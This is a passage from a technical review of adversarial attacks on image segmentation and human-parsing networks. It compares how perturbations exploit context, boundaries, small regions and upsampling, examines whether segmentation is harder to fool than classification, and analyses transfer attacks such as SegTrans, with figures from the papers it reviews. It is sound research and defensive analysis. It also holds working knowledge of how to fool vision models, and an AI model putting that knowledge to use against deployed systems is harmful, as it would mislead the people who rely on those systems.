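| FCN | 66% | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 64% | 56% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 67% | 79% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 73% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 72% | 85% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| U-Net | 34% | 76% | 70% | 60% | 47% |

Altering only distant pixels barely affected the plain FCN, but the attack relabelled 29% of the targeted pixels when it could also alter their immediate surroundings.

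In the tests behind the distance columns, the largest colour changes averaged between 0.25 and 0.49, or roughly 64 to 125 steps out of 255, which anyone would notice. The tests prove that influence travels 100 pixels and more in networks with wide context, but not that an attacker could use it with changes limited to 8/255.

Nakka and Salzmann's figures fit a narrower claim about context better than their conclusion that more accurate networks are more sensitive to these attacks. DRN is slightly less accurate than FCN but almost twice as vulnerable at the small budget, and U-Net is among the most vulnerable networks in the table despite being by far the least accurate.

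They also looked for the patches where a change does the most damage, by penalizing the number of patches altered, and then attacked only those. With changes confined to 5% of the static area, the attack relabelled 44% of the targeted pixels in PSANet, 21% in PSPNet and DANet, and 1% in FCN. For PASCAL VOC, the figures in the supplement are 68% for PSANet and 13% for FCN. The table in the main text repeats the Cityscapes figures for PASCAL VOC, probably by mistake.

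A single patch in the centre of the image, computed on 100 images and tested on 400 others, produced a similar pattern. When it covered 2.3% of the image, it changed the labels of 60% of all pixels in PSANet, 11% in PSPNet and 4% in FCN. When it covered 9%, it changed 90%, 83% and 18%. These figures include pixels under the patch, so in FCN the damage extended only a little beyond the patch.

Nakka and Salzmann's main experiment included pedestrians among its targets but did not divide them into body parts. Their results probably apply to CE2P to some degree, because its pooling comes from PSPNet. A direct test would alter only the background of LIP images, at an ordinary perturbation budget, and count how many shoe and leg pixels switch between left and right labels.

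### Boundaries and low confidence

At the edge between the coat and the wall behind it, the predicted class has to change from "coat" to "background". Networks usually compute logits on a coarse grid and interpolate between the grid points, so the logits change gradually across the edge. Suppose grid points are 4 pixels apart, and the "coat" logit is 6 higher than the "background" logit at one point and 6 lower at the next. From the first point to the second, the difference at each pixel is 6, 3, 0, -3 and -6. An attack that lowers this difference by 3.14, as in the earlier example, mislabels the coat pixel where it is 3 but not the one where it is 6.

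The same perturbation makes the wall pixels on the other side harder to flip, because it increases the lead of "background" there. Moving a boundary therefore causes errors on only one side of it. Boundary pixels are easy to flip individually because their margins are low, but flipping pixels on both sides of the edge requires the shared perturbation to shift their scores in opposite directions.

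*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* builds an attack, EroSeg, on differences in confidence. A pixel's confidence is the highest probability that the network gives to any class there. EroSeg starts with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raises this threshold at each iteration *t*:

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-0.8)\,e^{-0.8t}.$$

The threshold rises to 91.0% after one iteration, 96.0% after two and 99.6% after five. The sleeve pixel from the first section, at 69%, is in the starting set. A coat pixel at 90% joins after one iteration, and a pixel at 99.5% joins after five. Each selected pixel contributes its cross-entropy, weighted 0.7 for objects and 0.3 for background.

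The paper describes this as a perturbation that spreads from vulnerable pixels to their stable neighbours, but the formula orders pixels only by confidence and includes no distances. The spread is spatial only to the extent that uncertain pixels lie along edges and share features with adjacent pixels.

EroSeg needs fewer iterations than ordinary PGD. Against general segmentation networks on PASCAL VOC at 8/255, it reduced mIoU to below 5% in seven iterations, whereas ten iterations of PGD reduced it only to 8.6% on DeepLabV3 and 8.1% on PSPNet. EroSeg also outperformed SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, an attack that concentrates on regions and their boundaries, at every iteration count from 3 to 50.

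It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from starting with uncertain pixels, because EroSeg also leaves mislabelled pixels out of its starting set and gives objects more weight than background. Masked cross-entropy leaves out mislabelled pixels throughout the attack, but the comparison does not include it. In a separate test, attacking only the objects worked better than attacking all pixels, which agrees with the result for the human-only loss in *HPattack*.

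Another test in *Erosion Attack* restricted the attack to correctly labelled pixels with a confidence of 1, and the attack had almost no effect. The paper takes this as evidence that such pixels are stable. But the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes when the probability of the correct class is 1, so rounding errors may determine the signs of many of its components. Repeating the test with a loss based on logits, such as DAG's, would show whether confident pixels are hard to flip or whether cross-entropy provides too little usable gradient.

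The paper also partly disputes the argument about context. It holds that neighbouring pixels and the wider scene help a network correct the local errors a perturbation causes. Both effects are plausible. A network can use intact surroundings to correct a few altered pixels, but it can also misclassify unaltered pixels when an attacker has changed their surroundings. Most attacks change the whole picture, so they leave no reliable surroundings for the network to use.

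Edges are a known weakness of human parsing models on unaltered pictures. PRISM scores low along boundaries, and Ruan and colleagues improved CE2P by adding an edge branch to the version with context and fine-resolution features. The branch raised mIoU from 51.54% to 52.56% and left-leg IoU from 56.31% to 59.66%. The doubled contour step in *HPattack* added little, but that test did not measure which pixels flip first. EroSeg's tests did not include parsers.

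### Small regions

Most pixels in a small region lie near its boundary. In a glove of 12 by 12 pixels, 75% of the pixels are within 3 pixels of the edge, compared with about 8% in a coat of 150 by 150 pixels. A small region also covers few cells of the coarse feature grid, so its features mix with those of its surroundings. It also contributes little to a training loss averaged over pixels.

Halmosi and colleagues found signs of such a size bias by comparing the usual mIoU, which pools pixel counts across all images, with the average of the per-image scores. Suppose one picture contains a coat of 10,000 pixels, all labelled correctly, and another contains a coat of 100 pixels, all missed. The usual IoU for "coat" is 10,000/10,100, or 99%, while the average over the two pictures is 50%.

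The two methods gave very different results for the networks that Croce and colleagues had trained on attacked images. The table gives PASCAL VOC results for the larger of the two such networks that Halmosi and colleagues tested. Its "attacked" column shows the result under the most damaging of ten attacks at 8/255.

| | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Usual mIoU | 73.53% | 32.66% |
| Accuracy on object pixels | 88.53% | 55.50% |
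| Image-averaged mIoU without background | 43.48% | 7.51% |

More than half of the object pixels kept their correct labels, but the image-averaged score fell by 83%. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the training preserves the largest objects at the expense of small ones. Their sample label maps fit this explanation, since the attack erased small birds completely but left much of a large bird intact.

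They do not break the scores down by object size, so the evidence for the bias is indirect. It also comes from networks with some robustness. Networks trained only on unaltered pictures scored 0.00% on every measure under the same attacks, so large objects had no advantage. A bias might still appear in these networks at a smaller attack budget.

Large uniform areas seem to benefit in a similar way. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set. A PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained only on images attacked with SegPGD had 46.15% accuracy over all pixels under attack, but only 9.06% on object pixels. Even on unaltered images, its accuracy on object pixels was only 38.46%.

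If the size bias holds for human parsing, an attack with a small budget should remove gloves, socks and sunglasses while the coat and legs are still in place. CE2P already scores only 39.09%, 49.67% and 32.73% on these three classes on unaltered LIP images. The effect of an attack is still a prediction, because the parsers in *HPattack* collapsed altogether and the paper reports no scores by class for that experiment.

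Such an attack would barely affect standard metrics. If CE2P lost all three classes completely and nothing else changed, its label map would be useless for editing eyewear, but its mIoU would drop only from 53.1% to 47.0% and its pixel accuracy would hardly fall.

### Enlarging the feature grid

The layers that enlarge the feature grid to the size of the picture are often called the decoder. Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper (2023), in *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling*, investigated whether this step adds a weakness of its own. The simplest way to double the length of a row of values is to insert zeros, so that 4, 4, 4, 4 becomes 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0. A flat signal has turned into one that alternates as fast as possible. In terms of frequencies, the spectrum of the longer row is

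$$\mathcal F(I^{\text{up}})_k = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} e^{-2\pi i\,jk/N}\, I_j, \qquad k = 0,\dots,2N-1,$$

where *N* is the original length. The sum repeats itself after *N* frequencies, so the upper half of the spectrum is a false copy of the lower half.

A filter then has to remove the copy. Linear interpolation replaces each zero with the average of its neighbours, which suppresses much of the alternation but blurs real edges. A transposed convolution learns the filter during training, but this filter is usually only 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 pixels, whereas the ideal one is infinitely wide. When a filter of width 3 doubles the size, neighbouring outputs also alternate between receiving contributions from one input and from two, which produces a grid pattern. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that an attacker can amplify these patterns and that wider filters would reduce them.

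The experiment used PASCAL VOC and a network similar to U-Net, changing only the size of the upsampling filters. All the attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| mIoU (%) | 2×2 filter | 7×7 filter | 11×11 filter with a parallel 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 78.34 | 78.92 | 79.33 |
| FGSM | 47.02 | 49.24 | 51.25 |
| SegPGD, 3 iterations | 23.06 | 26.53 | 27.49 |
| SegPGD, 20 iterations | 5.54 | 7.17 | 7.08 |

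The wider filters helped against every attack, but after 20 iterations the gain was about 1.5 points, compared with a loss of more than 70 from the attack. Filters wider than about 13 by 13 brought no further improvement. Upsampling therefore seems to contribute to the weakness but isn't its main cause.

The rest of the experiment only partly supports the false-frequency explanation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies values and produces strong grid patterns, yet it kept an mIoU of 7.65% after 20 attack iterations, slightly more than the widest learned filter in the table. However, the benefit of wider upsampling filters does not come simply from a larger decoder. When Agnihotri and colleagues enlarged the filters in decoder layers that do not upsample, the mIoU after 20 iterations fell from 5.54% to 3.20% and then to 2.21%.

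These results also complicate the argument that context makes predictions fragile, because a wider upsampling filter uses more of the feature grid yet made the network slightly more robust. Context from a few neighbouring cells may affect robustness differently from context from the whole picture.

CE2P enlarges its features with bilinear interpolation rather than learned upsampling filters, so the grid patterns of small transposed convolutions are unlikely to have caused its failure. Blurring is more relevant. Agnihotri and colleagues note that networks with bilinear upsampling smooth over edges and often miss thin details, which in a parser would include straps, scarves and the gaps between fingers. However, their main comparison under attack doesn't include bilinear interpolation.

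### Left and right, coat and upper clothes

The left and right arms look alike, so an attack might be expected to swap their labels first. Parsers make this mistake even without an attack. Liang and colleagues show an image where an earlier parser labels the left arm as the right one, and they note that views from behind make the two sides more ambiguous. Coats and upper clothes differ mainly in length, thickness and what is worn beneath them, which a patch of fabric may not reveal.

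Whether these confusions come first under attack is a conjecture, and a small margin is not enough to support it. In the linear approximation, the budget needed to turn the correct class *y* into class *k* at one pixel is

$$\epsilon_k \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_k) \rVert_1}.$$

If two classes depend on nearly the same features, their logits are close, so the numerator is small. But changing the image then tends to move both logits together, so the denominator is small too.

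At the sleeve pixel, "coat" leads "upper clothes" by 0.8 and "background" by 4.0. If the absolute gradients add up to 20 for the first difference and 200 for the second, the attacker would need a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255) to reach "upper clothes" but only 0.02 (about 5/255) to reach "background". The most similar class would be harder to reach. Other gradients would reverse the order, so the logits alone do not determine which class is easier to reach.

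The parser's dependence on context gives the conjecture some support for left and right labels. The context module raised the IoU of both the left and right shoe by more than 6 points, so disturbing that context could remove the parser's best clue to which side a shoe is on, even if the parser can still tell that it is a shoe. Dresses and coats gained 4 to 6 points from the same module and might be vulnerable in the same way.

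A confusion matrix would settle the matter by counting, for each true class, which wrong labels the flipped pixels receive. The perturbation budget would have to be small, perhaps 0.5/255 or 1/255, because at 8/255 an undefended parser fails almost everywhere and we can't tell which failures come first. The attack would also have to be untargeted, unlike HPattack, which pushes every human pixel towards background and so fixes the wrong label in advance.

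## Is segmentation easier to fool than image classification?

Researchers have given opposite answers. Treu and colleagues write that networks that segment people are harder to fool than classifiers, and a theorem from 2020 seems to explain why. Matyasko and colleagues call it a mistake to believe that segmentation models are inherently more robust, although they also describe them as significantly harder to attack. The disagreement is partly about what counts as fooling a label map and partly about whether "harder" means that an attack takes longer to compute or needs a larger change to the image.

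### One wrong pixel, half of them, or all

A classifier gives a picture one label, so each correctly classified picture has one threshold, the smallest budget at which some perturbation changes that label. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so each pixel has its own threshold. In a hypothetical four-pixel picture showing only a coat, an attacker who targets each pixel separately, ignoring the others, might need budgets of 0.5, 1, 3 and 9 to change their labels, in units of 1/255.

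| The attack succeeds if | Budget needed (in units of 1/255) |
|---|---|
| at least one pixel is wrong | 0.5 |
| at least half are wrong | 1 or more |
| at least three quarters are wrong | 3 or more |
| all four are wrong | 9 or more |

If ε<sub>a</sub> is the threshold of pixel *a*, the two extremes are

$$\epsilon_{\text{one}} = \min_a \epsilon_a, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{all}} \ge \max_a \epsilon_a.$$

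The second is only a lower bound because one perturbation has to flip every pixel, and the pixels may require opposite changes. Suppose the third pixel flips once the changes to two colour values add up to 6, which can be done by raising each value by 3 steps. The fourth flips once the second change exceeds the first by 18, which can be done by lowering the first value by 9 and raising the second by 9. To meet both conditions, the second value has to rise by at least 12 while the first falls by 6. The budget for all four pixels is then 12, although each could be flipped alone with a budget of 9 or less.

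A classifier with a threshold of 2 would be harder to fool than this label map if one wrong pixel counts, and easier if all four must be wrong. The same can happen within a single network. Suppose a simple classifier uses the label map and outputs "coat" as long as at least half of the pixels have that label. Its output changes when three pixels are wrong, so its threshold is at least 3. This is above the budget needed for one wrong pixel and, if the first three pixels can flip together at 3, below the budget needed for all four. Real classifiers don't count labels this way, but in this example the ranking depends on the measure even though the network, picture and budget are the same.

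In practice, one wrong pixel is too weak a criterion for a successful attack. SCHNet has a pixel accuracy of 90.04% on LIP, which would mean about 23,000 wrong pixels in an unaltered 480 by 480 picture. Even if only new errors count, some pixel on the edge of a sleeve will have a margin close to zero, so a tiny change to the picture could flip it. Requiring every pixel to flip is too strict, which is why Rony and colleagues required only 99%.

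Most studies fix the attack budget and report pixel accuracy, the share of pixels still labeled correctly after the attack. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of whole images still classified correctly. At a budget of 2, the attacker can flip at most two of the four pixels above, so pixel accuracy is still at least 50%, but the same budget is enough to make the classifier with a threshold of 2 misclassify the image. Segmentation can therefore score better simply because a label map degrades gradually.

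### Evidence that the attack is harder to compute

Croce and colleagues describe attacking segmentation as a much harder optimisation problem than attacking classification. One perturbation has to change the predictions for 100,000 pixels or more, preferably within a few iterations, and the usual loss gives much of its weight to pixels that are already misclassified. Their attacks improved substantially when they raised the number of iterations from 50 to 300, but going on to 500 lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about another 0.1 points.

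They also see their training results as a sign of the difficulty. On PASCAL VOC, they trained a network for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) against a two-step attack, and it kept only 2.6% pixel accuracy at 4/255. The same number of steps and epochs is enough to produce robust classifiers on ImageNet. But ImageNet has more than a million training images, while the PASCAL VOC training set had 8,498, so each epoch involved much less training. With 300 epochs and the same two-step attack, the network kept 86.5%. Too little training therefore explains at least part of the failure, which makes the comparison weaker evidence about the attack than it first seems.

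Treu and colleagues tested attacks designed for classifiers, including FGSM, BIM and PGD, on YOLACT, a network that finds each person in a photograph and outlines them separately. With default settings, the attacks did less damage than random noise. This is surprising, because random noise usually does little, but the result depended on the settings. After searching for better parameters, Treu and colleagues measured the following average precision scores on 1,000 photographs. The scores run from 0 to 100 and compare the people found after the attack with those found before it, so a low score means a strong attack.

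| Attack on YOLACT | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 58.37 |
| FGSM | 49.71 |
| DeepFool | 42.23 |
| BIM | 40.87 |
| PGD | 3.74 |

After tuning, PGD made nearly all the people disappear. An attack that fails on a new task with its default settings may only need tuning, so the failure doesn't show that the task is safe. The tuning may also have changed the size of the perturbations, so the results before and after it can't be treated as a comparison at a fixed perturbation budget.

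The experiment is also only loosely related to human parsing. YOLACT has one part that decides whether an object is a person and another that draws the outline, and these older attacks targeted the first part. If the score for "person" drops far enough, the whole outline disappears, so the attacker doesn't have to flip thousands of separate decisions as they would with a parser.

### A theorem that more outputs bring robustness

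Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, give a mathematical reason to expect segmentation to be robust. They treat each pixel as a separate task and average the loss over all *M* of them. Vulnerability is the largest change in this average that a perturbation of a given length can cause. For very small perturbations, it is proportional to the length of the average gradient,

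$$R = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i,$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of the loss at pixel *i* with respect to the colours of the picture. Its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert R\rVert_2^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathbb{E}\lVert r_i\rVert_2^2 + 2\sum_i\sum_{j<i}\mathbb{E}[r_i\cdot r_j]\Big).$$

If the gradients are unrelated and each averages to zero, the second sum is zero. The first sum has *M* terms of equal size, so vulnerability is proportional to 1/√*M*. For a label map of 480 by 480 pixels, √*M* is 480, so an attack on the whole map would raise the average loss only 1/480 as fast as an attack on one pixel raises that pixel's loss. Mao and colleagues conclude that if there were infinitely many unrelated outputs, no perturbation could fool them all.

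Neighbouring pixels are related, of course, and the general theorem allows for this. Vulnerability is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\frac2M\sum_i\sum_{j<i}\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i,r_i)}}{M}}.$$

To see how much this matters, suppose that every pair of pixels has the same correlation ρ. The expression simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}.$$

If the pixels' gradients have a correlation ρ of only 0.01, the factor of 480 shrinks to 10, and at 0.25 it shrinks to 2. Adding more pixels then barely helps, because the factor cannot exceed 1/√ρ however large *M* becomes. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how closely the gradients agree, and a finer label map of the same person adds many pixels whose gradients agree with those of their neighbours.

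### Does the theorem apply to a strong attacker?

The algebra is sound, but several of the assumptions fit badly with the attacks in earlier sections. The most important is how the theorem measures the perturbation. Mao and colleagues use Euclidean length "without loss of generality", but their experiments, like most others, limit each colour value separately (an L-infinity limit). The choice changes the result. Suppose two distant pixels depend on entirely different colour values. Under a limit on total length, the attacker has to divide the perturbation between them, and each loss rises only 71% as much as it would alone. Under an L-infinity limit, changing one colour value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so both losses rise by the full amount and adding the second pixel doesn't make the first harder to attack.

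The theorem also assumes that the gradients average to zero "because the model is converged". Training to convergence brings the average gradient with respect to the network's weights close to zero, but the theorem needs this for the gradient with respect to the picture. That gradient may still average to roughly zero, though universal perturbations are a reason for caution, since they exploit directions that many pictures have in common.

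A rise in the average loss also doesn't determine how many pixels become wrong. If only two classes are in contention, a pixel is misclassified when its cross-entropy exceeds about 0.69. The average loss is about 0.69 when every pixel is just past that threshold, but also when 15% of the pixels have a probability of 0.01 for the correct class and the rest contribute almost nothing. The theorem can't be used to distinguish these two results. It also applies only to very small perturbations, whereas a strong attack recalculates the gradients hundreds of times as the image changes.

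Mao and colleagues tested the idea on DRN-105, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. They attacked random subsets of the output pixels and averaged the results over 20 draws. As the subsets grew, the average gradient shrank and accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks rose. Consistent with the theorem, accuracy rose fastest while the subsets were small and their pixels tended to lie far apart, then more slowly as they included more neighbouring pixels.

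The result could also reflect a weak attack. PGD ran for only 5 iterations at 4/255 and 10 at 8/255, and it maximized the plain average loss. With that loss, pixels that are already misclassified still influence the search, which matters when there are thousands of pixels but not when there is one. Accuracy would therefore rise with the size of the subset even if a suitable perturbation always existed and the attack failed to find it. Repeating the test with a stronger loss, such as masked cross-entropy, would show how much of the gain in accuracy remains.

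In the same paper, stronger attacks did much more damage. At a perturbation size of 4/255, a smaller version of the network fell from 48.58% mIoU to 26.35% under FGSM, 13.04% after 10 iterations of PGD and 10.15% after 100. Houdini, which targets mIoU directly, reduced it to 5.04%, about a tenth of the original score, despite any protection the network's many outputs gave.

Even if all its assumptions held, the theorem would not show whether segmentation is easier to fool than classification, because it compares attacks on few and on many outputs of the same network. A classifier is a different network, and its single gradient may be larger or smaller than that of a typical pixel. The theorem also concerns damage to all the outputs together. If the attacker needs only one wrong pixel, adding outputs can never make the attack harder, because the smallest perturbation that changes any pixel's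 label cannot grow when there are more pixels to choose from.

### How the belief in inherent robustness arose

Matyasko and colleagues trace the mistaken belief to early attacks such as those in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2018). At the time, few researchers had studied adversarial examples on large datasets for tasks as complex as segmentation. According to *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), the 2018 experiments used FGSM and its iterative variants on images from PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. Networks with residual connections, which carry features past some of the layers, withstood the attacks better than networks based on the older VGG design, even though the VGG-based networks have far more capacity. Processing images at several scales also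 helped.

These findings rank segmentation networks against one another. Arnab and colleagues also refer to inherent robustness in their abstract when recommending some segmentation models over others for safety-critical uses. Mao and colleagues make the broader claim that segmentation itself is more robust than classification. They cite Arnab and colleagues and the Houdini paper for this claim and offer their own theorem as the explanation.

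The early figures were also too favourable to segmentation models. Mao and colleagues point out that the iterative attack in the 2018 study took 5 steps at a budget of 4/255. Later attacks take hundreds of steps. Matyasko and colleagues, crediting Gu and colleagues, say that segmentation models are as vulnerable as classifiers under strong attacks. Establishing that requires testing both kinds of model under the same conditions, so stronger attacks on segmentation alone are not enough.

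### Tiny budgets are enough against undefended networks

The best argument that segmentation is not inherently robust is how little an attacker has to change. The table gives pixel accuracy for three networks that were not trained to resist attacks. Matyasko and colleagues attacked the two PSPNets, and for these the table compares ordinary cross-entropy with the best of six losses at each budget. All of these attacks used 300 iterations and the same optimiser. The last row shows the PASCAL VOC network from earlier sections, a UPerNet that Croce and colleagues attacked with their ensemble, SEA.

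| Pixel accuracy (%) | Unaltered | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, cross-entropy | 95.3 | 22.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, best loss | 95.3 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC, cross-entropy | 91.9 | 48.1 | 23.1 | 13.2 |
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC, best loss | 91.9 | 32.4 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, SEA | 93.4 | 70.0 | 31.1 | 4.9 |

The UPerNet's mIoU fell even faster, from 77.2% to 36.9%, 8.6% and 0.6%. Changes of 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 are smaller than one colour step, so saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round them away. The results at those sizes are still a useful measure of how fragile the network is.

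The paired rows show that an attack can be "harder" because it takes a longer search or because it needs a larger change to the image. On PASCAL VOC at 1/255, ordinary cross-entropy left 13.2% of the pixels correct, while a better loss left 0.1% on the same network with the same permitted change. Perturbations that flip nearly every pixel existed within that limit, but the weaker search missed them. The length of the search depends on the attack method and will fall as methods improve, whereas the size of the change needed depends on the network. A segmentation network can therefore take a long search to fool and still offer almost no protection against small changes.

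Undefended classifiers also fall to near-zero accuracy at similar budgets, so these figures cannot show whether segmentation is easier to fool. Croce and colleagues note that normally trained ImageNet classifiers are not robust even at 1/255. Two such classifiers that they list drop from 80.9% and 81.2% accuracy on unaltered images to 0.0% at 4/255.

The choice of network also makes a large difference. At a perturbation size of 0.25/255 on PASCAL VOC, the PSPNet still labeled 32.4% of pixels correctly and the UPerNet 70.0%, although the UPerNet faced an ensemble of attacks. Because these two segmentation networks differ by almost 38 points on the same dataset, comparing one of them with a classifier would reveal little about the two tasks.

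### The closest thing to a fair comparison

A fair test would use the same backbone, images and attack budget for both tasks. Croce and colleagues come closest, though this was not their purpose. They took classifiers that others had trained on attacked ImageNet images, used them as segmentation backbones, and continued training on attacked images from the new datasets. They report results at 4/255 for both the original classifiers and the finished segmentation networks. The last column below divides each score under attack by the score on unaltered images.

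| Backbone and task | Metric | Unaltered (%) | 4/255 (%) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | accuracy | 72.7 | 49.5 | 68% |
| ConvNeXt-T, PASCAL VOC | pixel accuracy | 92.7 | 88.6 | 96% |
| ConvNeXt-T, PASCAL VOC | mIoU | 75.2 | 64.9 | 86% |
| ConvNeXt-T, ADE20K | pixel accuracy | 70.5 | 55.5 | 79% |
| ConvNeXt-T, ADE20K | mIoU | 31.7 | 17.2 | 54% |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | accuracy | 69.2 | 44.4 | 64% |
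| ViT-S, ADE20K | pixel accuracy | 69.1 | 55.3 | 80% |
| ViT-S, ADE20K | mIoU | 28.7 | 14.9 | 52% |

Whether segmentation looks more robust than classification depends on the metric, even with the same networks and attacks. It looks more robust in every case when measured by pixel accuracy, but less robust on ADE20K, with both backbones, when measured by mIoU.

The answer also depends on what counts as a successful attack. At 4/255, the ConvNeXt-T classifier is wrong on about half of the ImageNet pictures, while the PASCAL VOC network with the same backbone still labels 88.6% of pixels correctly on average. If each picture counts equally in that average, at most 12% of the pictures can have 99% of their pixels mislabeled, since a larger share would pull the average below 88.6%. By that standard, the segmentation network is much harder to fool than the classifier. But if a single wrong pixel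 counts as a failure, the segmentation network already fails on many unaltered pictures.

The table can't settle the question because the classifiers and segmentation networks differ in too many other ways. The classifiers choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the segmentation networks choose among 21 on PASCAL VOC and 151 on ADE20K. On PASCAL VOC, a network that labelled everything as background would score about 74% pixel accuracy under any attack. The segmentation networks were also trained further on attacked pictures after the classifiers were finished, which may have made the backbone itself more robust.

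None of these studies compares attacks on a classifier and a segmentation network that share a backbone, images and attack budget, so whether segmentation is generally easier or harder to fool remains unproven. The evidence does support the narrower claims that finding one perturbation for a whole label map takes more work than the standard attack on a classifier, and that this extra work does not protect a network trained only on unaltered images.

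The missing experiment for human parsing would be fairly simple. Researchers could freeze CE2P's ResNet-101 backbone and train two outputs on the LIP pictures, one that produces the label map and one that predicts whether the person is wearing a coat. For each picture that both outputs handle well, they would find the smallest perturbation that changes the coat prediction and the smallest ones that flip 1%, 50% and 99% of the correctly labelled pixels. Both searches should use attacks suited to their task and run until more iterations stop helping. The results would form a curve for the parser and a single threshold for the classifier. The point where they cross would show how much of the label map an attacker can ruin before changing the coat prediction takes a smaller perturbation.

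## Do the attacks work without access to the model, after compression or in the physical world?

Most of the attacks described so far use the gradients of the target network and give it the altered image exactly as computed. In practice, the parser's weights may be secret, a website may compress the uploaded image, and a pattern on clothing reaches the parser only through a camera. Researchers have tested attacks under all three conditions, but on related models rather than on human parsers.

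### Why a perturbation often fails on another network

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate network and uses it against a different target. Let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the surrogate's gradient of one pixel's margin with respect to colour value *i*, and *h<sub>i</sub>* the target's. The attacker moves every value by ε against the sign of *g<sub>i</sub>*, so in the linear approximation the target's margin falls by

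$$\epsilon \sum_i h_i\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i) = (2s-1)\,\epsilon\sum_i |h_i|.$$

The right side assumes that all the target's gradients have the same size and that the two networks' gradients have the same sign for a share *s* of the values. The attack is as strong as a white-box attack when all the signs match, and has no effect on average when half of them match.

The coat pixel in the earlier example had a margin of 3.0, and a white-box attack at 8/255 lowered it by 3.14. If the surrogate gets 60% of the signs right, the margin falls by only 0.63 and the label doesn't change. Changing it would take a budget of about 38/255. The surrogate's perturbation is still about 20 times as effective as random noise.

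Undefended networks often fail at 1/255, well below an attacker's budget of 8/255. By the same formula, 56% agreement would then be enough, so transfer at 8/255 is a fairly easy test to pass.

*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why attacks fail to transfer between segmentation networks. First, the perturbation fits features peculiar to the surrogate, while the target may rely on others. The paper's heat maps show four networks responding to different regions of the same picture. Second, the target can use an object's context to correct errors, for instance by recognising a motorcycle from its rider. Song, Zhou and colleagues found that their attack did more damage when they removed the background. This is consistent with the second reason, but a picture without its background may also be harder to segment simply because it is unusual.

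### What SegTrans changes

SegTrans computes each step from fragments of the picture. It divides the picture into 16 cells, keeps one randomly placed rectangle in each and blacks out the rest. It does this five times per iteration and raises the total loss over the five versions:

$$\max_\delta \sum_{j=1}^{5} L\big(f_{\text{surrogate}}((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

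The mask *m<sub>j</sub>* is 1 inside the rectangles of version *j* and 0 elsewhere. With squares 32 pixels wide, which worked best, each version of a 480-by-480 picture would keep about 7% of the pixels. A perturbation that works on such fragments cannot depend on how the surrogate processes the whole scene. Song and colleagues also computed a perturbation from an all-black image. It lowered the target's mIoU by only 2.76 points, about as much as random noise did, so the attack must depend on the visible fragments.

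They tested every pairing of four general segmentation networks and three backbones at 8/255. Their "attack success rate" is how many mIoU points the target loses, not the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds. The table below gives the remaining mIoU instead. The target is DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone, which scores 75.6% on unaltered PASCAL VOC images.

| mIoU left (%), by surrogate | MobileNet backbone | ResNet-50 backbone | ResNet-101 backbone |
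|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 40.6 | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| PSPNet | 41.9 | 17.5 | 16.1 |
| DeepLabV1 | 37.6 | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 50.7 | 16.8 | 5.1 (white-box) |

The surrogate's backbone seems to matter more than the layers built on it, perhaps because networks with the same backbone usually start from the same pretrained weights. Song and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate has little impact, but the results in the table contradict this. The least effective surrogate was the same type of model as the target but had a MobileNet backbone. Attacks computed on FCN and DeepLabV1, which have only the backbone in common with the target, did more damage than an attack computed on the target itself. On Cityscapes, the same target's score fell from 64.1% to 2.4% or less with every ResNet-101 surrogate, and to between 15% and 20% with the MobileNet ones.

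The next table compares SegTrans with other attacks on two targets. The surrogate is FCN with ResNet-50 for the first target and DeepLabV3+ with MobileNet for the second. MI-FGSM, an older attack on classifiers, accumulates gradients over the iterations, and EBAD was designed to combine several surrogates. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per colour value for the FCN surrogate, calculated from Song and colleagues' image-quality scores.

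| | mIoU left, DeepLabV3+ (%) | mIoU left, PSPNet (%) | Typical change (colour steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.6 | 71.5 | 0 |
| PGD | 37.7 | 56.5 | 3.3 |
| CosPGD | 36.5 | 54.1 | 3.3 |
| SegPGD | 34.3 | 55.4 | 3.3 |
| EBAD | 25.7 | 45.7 | 3.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 24.5 | 44.3 | 6.3 |
| SegTrans | 13.0 | 40.2 | 7.5 |

SegPGD and CosPGD improve on PGD when the attacker has the target model's weights, but hardly improve on it when the attacker has to use a surrogate model. Their better weighting of pixels helps fit the attack to the surrogate, which is a different network from the target.

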